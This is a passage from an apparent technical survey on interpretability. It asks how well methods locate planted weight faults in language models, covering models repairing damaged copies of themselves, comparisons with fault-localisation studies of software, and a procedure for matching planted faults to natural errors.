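### Eight damaged rows in a 27-billion-parameter model

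In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 27B to repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight neighbouring rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise. Each row controls one coordinate of what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

They tried three strengths of noise on 24 easy maths problems, with four answers to each.

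| Noise, as a multiple of the matrix's normal spread | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No damage | 69.8% |
| 20 | 70.8% |
| 60 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 0.0% |

Fan and colleagues used the strongest dose of damage because only that dose broke the model. The editing model ran on undamaged weights, and they told it only that some of the damaged copy's values were corrupted. It could read that copy's weights and internal values, run the copy, and test changes to it, but they gave it no clean copy to compare with. They hadn't blocked access to the original files, but none of the editing model's code opened them.

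The editor first concluded, wrongly, that the fault was in the earliest layers, because the copy's internal values grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. Editing those layers didn't help. The editor then divided the largest absolute weight in each MLP and linear-attention output matrix by that matrix's median absolute weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for any other, and the editor then named the correct matrix.

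The damage was fairly easy to find with a one-line statistic because the dose was so large. With the same random draws at a tenth of the strength, or 20 times the normal spread, the ratio would have been about 140, and at least one healthy matrix would have ranked higher. That dose caused no measurable errors. At 60 times the spread, the ratio would have been about 420, easily the highest, although accuracy had barely changed. Only the largest of the three doses broke the model.

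To repair the damage, the editor capped all weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and in 19 others from the early layers it had first suspected. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this edit separately on 200 new problems.

| State of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| All 20 matrices capped | 33.0% |
| Only the named matrix capped | 55.0% |

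Capping only the 19 other matrices left the copy broken. The editor's accuracy depends on what counts as its answer. It singled out the right matrix in its final report, which is an exact hit. If the answer is the list of matrices it changed, only one in 20 was correct.

This was a single session, so it doesn't give a hit rate. Fan and colleagues also ran one session each with the 2B, 4B and 9B models of the same family, with noise at about the same relative depth. The 2B model made no edit, and the edits by the other two left accuracy at zero. Those failures alone don't show that the smaller models missed the damage, because a model could find it and still repair it badly.

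Fan and colleagues give a good reason for planting damage, which is that a successful repair then certainly exists. If a model fails to fix a natural weakness in itself, it may be because no change to its weights would fix it.

### Damaged layer pairs in five small models

The second weight-repair study from that month, *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026), has more sessions. The researchers damaged two layers in each of five models and had an outside language model choose the repairs. The damaged models' task was to complete a sentence with an adjective such as "hot" or "cold". In each damaged layer, the researchers made a low-rank change to 64 columns of an MLP output matrix, which pushed the output towards hesitation words and away from the answers.

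The outside model received the damaged model's outputs, summary statistics about its weights and activations, and a ranking of layers by how abnormal they looked. It chose which layers to edit and how, and could test up to five edits. Most of the edits removed a direction from selected columns, an operation called projection.

The results below are averages over three versions of each fault. Weight error is the distance from the original weights, divided by the size of the planted change. It is 1 for the damaged model and 0 after exact restoration.

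| Model | Damaged layers | Healthy accuracy | Damaged accuracy | Repaired accuracy | Weight error after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7, 10 | 65.6% | 65.1% | 63.0% | 0.27 |
| PubMedBERT | 7, 10 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2 | 18, 22 | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% | 0.07 |
| Pythia | 2, 4 | 70.3% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16, 20 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.06 |

On this test, the fault had almost no effect on the two BERT models, but it lowered BERT's accuracy from 53.1% to 13.0% on a second test with different sentence structures.

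Bolla and colleagues don't give an overall count of how often the editor chose the true layers, but most of it can be worked out from the weight errors. If the two layers carry equal damage, an edit that misses one of them leaves an error of at least $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. A single miss in three sessions would then raise the average to at least 0.24. The averages for SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 are far below that, so the final edits in all nine of their sessions must have included both layers. The averages for the BERT models are too high to show whether their edits did too.

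In five more sessions on SmolLM2 with varied faults, the final edit covered every damaged layer. In one session with four damaged layers, the editor first changed only two, and the model answered 12 of 64 questions correctly. After seeing the test results, the editor changed all four, and the model answered 49 correctly. Across all 20 sessions, the editor found every damaged layer in at least 14, and whether it did in the other six is undetermined.

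This result wasn't entirely due to the editor. A fixed rule that used no language model and simply edited the two layers ranked as most abnormal left the same weight error as the editor on SmolLM2 and Pythia. The ranking also suited the fault. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that they planted low-rank damage and provided tools well matched to it.

A separate experiment combined three kinds of damage in each model: a disturbed attention head, two MLP layers with rescaled weights, and a change to selected MLP columns. The language model that proposed repairs identified the injected locations in all 15 cases. A script that tested the same number of repairs reached the same final accuracy.

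The scripted repairs did much worse when bad training caused the failure. Bolla and colleagues trained models on unrelated text, at too high a learning rate, or with flipped labels. On average, the repairs changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Such training can change weights throughout a model, so there may have been no single faulty layer to find.

### Why a working repair doesn't prove the location

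Bolla and colleagues use a small example to show that a repair can restore a model's behaviour without restoring its weights. In it, a healthy column of weights is (1, 2), and the fault adds (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Subtracting the fault exactly restores (1, 2), while projection removes the whole horizontal component and leaves (0, 2). Both methods remove the fault, but projection also removes the 1 that was in the healthy weights.

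An example with two layers shows the problem of locating the fault. Suppose layer A writes the vector above to the residual stream, an undamaged layer B then adds (0, 1), and the rest of the network receives only the sum.

| State | Layer A writes | Layer B writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Damaged | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Exact subtraction in A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
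| Projection in A | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Compensation in B | (4, 2) | (−3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The edit to layer B restores the sum exactly, although B was never faulty. Projection edits the faulty layer but doesn't quite restore the sum, so anyone who judged the fault's location by the output would prefer B. Editing B can compensate for the fault as long as the fault adds the same vector on every input, or B's input contains enough information to compute what to subtract.

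Bolla and colleagues' results include several real cases in which behaviour and location come apart:

- **The answers return, but the fault stays.** LoRA leaves a model's weights as they are and trains a small correction on top. On SmolLM2, 32 training examples raised accuracy from 2.1% to 87.0%, above the healthy model's 75.0%. The weight error was 1.01, so the planted fault was still there.
- **A random edit improves the score.** The best of five random edits to BERT, which knew nothing about the fault's location, gave an average accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 65.6% for the healthy model. The average weight error was 1.11, so the weights had moved further from the originals than the fault had moved them.
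- **The right layers give a failed repair.** One projection on Pythia used the correct pair of layers but the wrong direction, and accuracy stayed at 0%.
- **A partial repair beats a complete one.** With the combined damage in Qwen2.5, fixing the attention head and the rescaled layers gave 81.8%. Fixing the MLP columns as well lowered this to 80.7%, but reduced the weight error from 0.23 to 0.05.
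- **A correct repair makes things worse.** Fixing only the attention head in SmolLM2 lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 61.5%, although it brought the weights closer to the originals.

The last two differences may partly be noise, since each accuracy is an average over three faults and 64 questions. The LoRA result is too large to be explained that way. It is also the most serious problem for tests that rely on behaviour, because an experimenter who judged the repair only by the model's answers would have no reason to suspect that the fault was still in place.

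Fan and colleagues tested the parts of the edit separately, which gives stronger evidence than a successful repair alone. Changing the named matrix restored most of the accuracy, while changing the others did not. But the same check would also point to layer B in the example above, so the record of where the damage was is still necessary.

### What a clean copy adds

| Test | Clean copy | What the procedure had to name | Result |
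|---|---|---|---|
| Karamat and colleagues, comparison | Yes | Block and matrix | Correct at every tested site |
| Karamat and colleagues, scaling | No | Block | 8 of 8 single faults |
| Youssef and colleagues, row similarity | No | Edited layer | Visible in two of three models, no hit rate |
| Fan and colleagues, 27B model | No | Matrix | Correct in the one session |
| Bolla and colleagues, low-rank faults | No | All damaged layers | Correct in at least 14 of 20 sessions |
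| Bolla and colleagues, combined faults | No | All three kinds of damage | 15 of 15 cases |

The hit rates are high with or without a clean copy of the model, but Karamat and colleagues could trace a fault to a single bit with a clean copy and only to a block without one. A clean copy also let them restore the original weights, which brought back full accuracy. Switching off the faulty block in the smaller model brought accuracy back to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage.

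A clean copy also removes the need to assume that damage looks abnormal. The 27B editor misinterpreted the growth of internal values across layers because it had no measurements of that growth in the healthy model. Comparing the damaged and healthy models would have shown no difference in these values before layer 30.

The procedures that don't use a clean copy all look for something unusual, such as a very sensitive block, a very large weight or rows that point the same way. They work if the fault differs from healthy parts more than healthy parts differ from each other. Most of the planted faults did, partly because the researchers chose or strengthened them until the model failed.

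But a test of error attribution is weak if it provides a clean copy of the model, because anyone with the original weights can subtract them from the damaged ones to find the damage. Karamat and colleagues object that reading and comparing complete models is slow. In their example with 16 blocks, their procedure needs about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. However, it also needs the clean model's internal values, which can only be computed by loading and running the clean model.

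Saving values in advance would avoid this. LM-Fix, an earlier tool that Karamat and colleagues describe, runs one fixed test input and compares the results with a stored record. It can miss faults that the test input doesn't activate.

### Faults in the embedding table

All of these faults are in later processing rather than encoding. Karamat and colleagues damaged attention and MLP matrices, and the other layer-level tests used MLP matrices or attention heads. The faults in BERT and PubMedBERT also count as later processing, even though these are encoder models, because the damaged layers come late in a 12-layer network. Fan and colleagues' software did not allow changes to the embedding table, so the editor couldn't have repaired a fault there directly.

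The closest cases are Jahan and colleagues' damaged embeddings and Rubin and colleagues' disturbances at layer 0, although the probe in the second study had to identify a sentence rather than the layer.

The high hit rates above may not carry over to encoding faults. One of Jahan and colleagues' operations swaps two rows of the embedding table, so the model reads each of two words as the other. The table still contains the same numbers, and its largest weight, median weight, average similarity between rows and the strength of its components are all unchanged. The weight statistics that exposed the other faults therefore can't detect the swap.

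Scaling the blocks wouldn't locate it either, because the table isn't part of any block. If the two words are rare, the average loss on a few hundred general questions might hardly change. A tester with a clean copy would easily see the difference in the embeddings of those two words if the comparison starts before the first block. If it starts after that block, the earliest difference would appear in the block's output, and the tester would report an encoding fault as a processing fault.

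## Judging whether results carry over to natural errors

Researchers cannot directly check whether a method that finds planted faults in a network also finds the causes of natural errors, because there is no record of the true causes to compare against. In ordinary software, programmers eventually fix real bugs, and each fix shows where the bug was, so researchers can run the same methods on planted and real faults and compare the scores.

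### Planted and real faults in software

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested seven methods on 310 real faults in open-source Java programs and 2,995 planted ones. They planted the faults in the same statements that programmers had changed to fix the real bugs. Each method ranked a program's statements by how suspicious they looked. Its score was the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements, so a lower score is better.

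Five of the methods are spectrum-based, which means they rate a statement as more suspicious if failing tests run it often and passing tests run it rarely. Metallaxis and MUSE are mutation-based, which means they make small changes to each statement and check whether the test results change.

| Method | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
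| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

Metallaxis ranked first on the planted faults and sixth on the real ones. Earlier studies, which relied mostly on planted faults, made ten claims that one method beats another. Seven held up on the new planted faults, but none held up on the real faults. Four of the differences went the other way on the real faults, and the other six were not statistically significant.

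The main reason is that a mutation-based method can often undo a planted fault exactly. In a talk on the study, Pearson and colleagues gave the example of a program that should compute an average as `sum / n` but computes `sum * n`. The method tries other operators in that line, finds one that makes the failing tests pass, and puts the line at the top of its ranking. A single small change almost never repairs a real fault. About 10% of the real faults involved statements that these methods cannot change, such as `break`, and those statements ranked last.

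Both problems can arise in networks. Bolla and colleagues planted low-rank damage and used repair tools suited to it, much as trying other operators suits a line of code where someone swapped an operator. A procedure that only scales blocks cannot identify the embedding table as the source of an error.

Planted faults are a better guide to how well tests detect real faults than to how well localisation methods find them. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite several studies, including one at Google, in which tests that caught planted faults also tended to catch real ones. Planted faults can therefore be realistic enough for grading tests and still give the wrong ranking of localisation methods.

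The nearest comparison for deep learning is Humbatova and colleagues' study of fault-localisation tools. DeepFD had the same average recall on their 13 planted faults as Neuralint and a third tool, UMLAUT, but lower precision than either. It was clearly ahead on the nine real faults. However, the real faults came from the collection DeepFD's developers had used to choose which kinds of fault it should detect, so its lead may have little to do with the faults being real.

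### Four differences between planted and natural faults

**Real faults often span several sites.** Each planted fault in that study was one wrong setting, while the real programs had an average of 2.7 wrong settings. Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of real bug fixes span several statements. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) gives an example of two interacting faults that cause a spectrum-based method to miss the faulty lines.

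Whether this makes planted faults easier to find depends on what counts as a success. DeepFD, which found 4 of the 13 planted faults, identified at least one wrong setting in 4 of the 9 real cases, but every wrong setting in only 2. The best method in the Java study scored 0.040 when finding any one faulty statement was enough, and a worse 0.191 when it had to find them all. The table uses the easier rule, which probably explains why the spectrum-based methods did slightly better on real faults there. Single-fault tests therefore overstate how well a method finds every cause of an error, but they may understate how often its first answer is one of the causes.

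**Learned instead of abrupt.** Most of the planted faults in this field are sudden changes to finished weights, while natural errors develop during training. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two ways of planting with 86 real faults in training code and data. They either changed the code or data and retrained the network, or damaged the network after training. For each test input $t$, they measured how often the faulty network was wrong where its healthy counterpart was right. With $p_M(t)$ for the planted fault and $p_F(t)$ for the real one, their two measures are

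$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M(t),\,p_F(t))}{\sum_t p_M(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M(t),\,p_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(p_M(t),\,p_F(t))}$$

Coupling is 1 if the real fault causes every error that the planted one does, at least as often. Overlap is 1 only if the two faults cause the same errors equally often. If a planted fault causes 5 errors, and a real fault causes those 5 and 45 others, the coupling is 1 and the overlap is 0.1.

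Faults planted before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in their favour. But they did not match the real faults closely, with a median overlap between about 0.15 and 0.25 depending on the kind of fault. Median overlap was below 0.20 for every kind planted after training. The comparison also favours planting before training, because the real faults were mistakes in training code or data.

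These measures describe which inputs go wrong, not where the fault is, so any conclusion about localisation scores is partly inference. An abrupt change leaves weights that the rest of the network has not adapted to. This should help methods that look for abnormal weights, and probably gradient-based scores as well. Bolla and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their scripted repairs worked on planted damage but did almost nothing for models spoiled by bad training.

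Slight planted faults make better tests than large ones, because a fault can be too conspicuous even when the network learns it through training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Comparing their internal values with those of the original models revealed that purpose, even on unrelated text. The researchers think these traces are much stronger than ordinary training would leave, and they recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the way such a model is trained strongly affects how interpretable it is. Hit rates on conspicuous faults are therefore probably higher than they would be on natural errors.

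A result can even reverse when the damage is milder. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, asked a vision-language model for the coordinates of an object in a picture, then covered all or part of the object with a patch. When the patch covered the whole object, Juanico restored the values from the undamaged picture in 500 of the final vector's 2,560 dimensions, choosing those that contribute most to writing coordinates. This helped more than restoring 500 random dimensions. When the patch covered only part of the object, restoring the top 1,000 dimensions did worse than restoring 1,000 random ones. The damage was in the input, not the weights, but a fault inside a network could cause the same reversal.

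Scores should be higher in networks as small as InterpBench's than in general models, because a guess is more likely to be right and there are fewer backup components to hide a fault. But a small network can also have peculiarities that make a good method fail.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gives some evidence on whether results carry over from a small network to a large one, though for circuits rather than faults. One of its methods, information flow routes, keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. On the small network with a known circuit, it had an AUC of 0.71, the same as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on blended inputs. On Llama-3.1 8B, with the same name-completion task, its circuits were 0.83 away from the full model's behaviour, further than random circuits at 0.74. The integrated-gradients circuits were only 0.01 away.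 AUC and distance from the full model's behaviour measure different things, but a gap that large suggests equal scores on the small network did not mean equal performance on the large one.

### Parenthesis errors with no single site

Natural errors can also lack a single origin. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven language models that often fail to close the right number of parentheses in code. For example, after `print(str(str(123`, a model should write three closing parentheses, which it can do with a single token. All seven models were always right when one or two were needed, but GPT-2 XL was wrong every time three or four were needed.

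Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens separately to each attention head and MLP neuron that writes to the final position, to see which closing token it favoured. Most heads and neurons favoured several closing tokens at once, and only a few were reliable. In CodeLlama-7B, one head in layer 30 was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100%. They conclude that the models have sound mechanisms, but a larger number of faulty ones outweigh them.

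No single site would then be to blame. Suppose two reliable heads each add 1 point to the right answer's lead, and 50 unreliable heads each subtract 0.06. The lead is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model is wrong. Repairing any one of the 50 raises the lead by only 0.06. Doubling the contributions of the two reliable heads raises it to +1, even though those heads weren't faulty.

The explanation is plausible. The boost did more than favour longer tokens, because answers with one or two parentheses stayed correct. But the boost is evidence of where the error can be repaired, which may not be where it originates. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Rai and colleagues also looked only at components that write directly to the output. A head that favours three parentheses when four are needed may be a carrier that received a wrong count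 from an earlier layer.

They also used activation patching, which can find earlier components, but only to choose which heads to boost. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such heads from earlier positions to the ten best heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Those five heads mattered to the task but were poor places to intervene, and the result doesn't show whether any of them was faulty.

A planted control could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would start with a model that closes parentheses correctly and make two damaged copies with the same error rate:

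- **Many weak faults:** dozens of late heads each get a small push towards the wrong token, too small to change an answer alone.
- **One early miscount:** a single early component passes on the wrong number of open parentheses, and the late heads remain intact.

If the logit lens finds many faulty heads in both copies, its results cannot support the claim that the natural error has many origins. For the copy with many weak faults, a fair score would be the share of the planted faults' combined effect that comes from the heads the method identifies.

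### Corrupted images in a vision-language model

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) assign an error to a stage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which an encoder turns an image into vectors and a 28-layer decoder writes a description. They made small pixel changes to 200 photographs, designed to make the model write "A coconut." These are deliberate attacks, so the results may not apply to blurred or noisy images.

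The attack first targeted the encoder alone. The researchers called it successful at that stage if its loss (the distance from the target) fell below 0.5. They then used the logit lens to find the rank of "coconut" among all 152,064 tokens. The table shows how the attack changed that rank, where negative numbers mean a move towards "coconut".

| Attack on the encoder | Description | Images | Change after the encoder | Change at the last layer |
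|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Mentions the target | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Successful | Does not mention it | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Unsuccessful | Counted as resistant | 153 (50 measured) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows and conclude that the encoder was affected about equally in both. They attribute the difference in outcome to the decoder, because the resistant images diverged from the target around layers 15 to 18.

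The evidence for this is weak. The bottom row contains the images on which the attack on the encoder fell short, so the two groups differ at the encoder by definition. The better comparison is between the top two rows, where the attack succeeded but the descriptions differed. The shift after the encoder was more than twice as large for the images whose descriptions mentioned the target, while the shifts at the last layer were similar. The middle row has only nine images, so this is not conclusive, but it points towards the encoder.

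A linear probe could also distinguish the top group from the bottom one right after the encoder, with an AUC of 0.858. The researchers warn that this result may be circular, because the loss that defines the groups comes from the same part of the model. They also say their evidence is correlational, since they couldn't get activation patching to work on this model. They cite earlier work in which objects in an image could be decoded with the logit lens only from the middle-to-late layers. The split at layers 15 to 18 may therefore mark the depth where the lens starts to work.

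Another result suggests a mistake in the code. Given the first word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, with and without the attack. The researchers call this an architectural constant, but a model that can describe images should give different scores for different images. It seems more likely that the image never reached this calculation.

The planted control here would bypass the attack and add a vector pointing towards "coconut" directly to the encoder's output:

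- **Equal shifts:** every image gets a vector of the same length, so any difference in outcome has to come from how the decoder handles it.
- **Unequal shifts:** half the images get a longer vector, chosen so that mainly those descriptions change. The difference in outcome then comes from the encoder's output.

If the logit lens also shows a split at layers 15 to 18 when the shifts are unequal, the depth of the split is not evidence that the decoder determines the outcome.

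### Whether failure on an easy case rules a method out

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test, so failure there should rule a method out for the most advanced language models too. However, the method may have failed because the test network is odd. For example, Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their own networks.

The software results are inconclusive. MUSE had the worst average score on both planted and real faults, as expected from the worst-case argument. But when Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven methods on each planted fault and averaged the ranks, MUSE came first, so someone using that measure would not have counted it as a failure.

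Whether a method's failure carries over to natural errors depends on its cause. Activation patching with values from another input put the counting example's processing fault in the wrong place because the two runs already differed in their tokens. This is true of every transformer, so the failure rules out using the method that way. Attribution patching missed an encoding fault because the gradient of $\max(0,\cdot)$ was zero. Many language models use smooth functions instead, so this failure may not carry over.

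If nobody knows why a method failed, the experimenter can test it on another network that implements the same program with different weights. With InterpBench, this could mean stopping training earlier, checking that the gradients are larger, and repeating the test. If the method still fails, small gradients can no longer explain the failure. If it succeeds, the first failure was mostly due to the network. Success on an easy case is weaker evidence than a failure whose cause is known, as Metallaxis shows.

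### Matching planted faults to a natural error

A test is most informative about a particular natural error if the planted faults resemble that error. The following procedure combines the precautions above:

1. **Collect many examples of the natural error and write down the rival explanations.** One example is rarely enough. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, found that 72% of the 310 real Python bugs they studied came with a single failing test. Many features of the program's behaviour then separated the failure from the successes equally well, and only some pointed to the place that needed fixing.
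2. **Plant a fault for each explanation.** Use the same model if possible, and adjust each fault until it produces similar wrong answers on the same inputs. Ahmed and colleagues' overlap can measure the match. If retraining is affordable, plant some of the faults before training.
3. **Vary the strength and number.** Include faults barely strong enough to cause the error, and spread some of them over several sites. Include healthy networks too.
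4. **Keep the analyst blind.** One person plants the faults and removes the labels, and another runs the method with settings fixed in advance. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their benchmark, which serves a similar purpose.
5. **Add a perfect and a random control.** Smytzek and Zeller registered their plan before computing any results. Their new weighting raised the share of bugs with a faulty line in first place from 15.3% to 16.1%. Random weights gave 17.3%, and weights based on the right answer gave 49.4%. The scoring could therefore have detected a real improvement, but the new weighting did not provide one.
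6. **Report mislocation by stage.** Give separate results for encoding and processing faults at each strength and number of sites, and say how often the method named a site in a healthy network.

The method's results for each stage show how much to trust its answer for the natural error. The invented method from the section on scoring was right in 34 of its 52 "processing" answers (65%) and 22 of its 28 "encoding" answers (79%). If both stages are equally likely beforehand, an "encoding" answer is more trustworthy, even though the method is better at recognising processing faults. These percentages apply to the natural error only as far as the planted faults resemble it. The overlap can show that the planted faults and the natural error affect the same inputs, but not that they arise in the same way.
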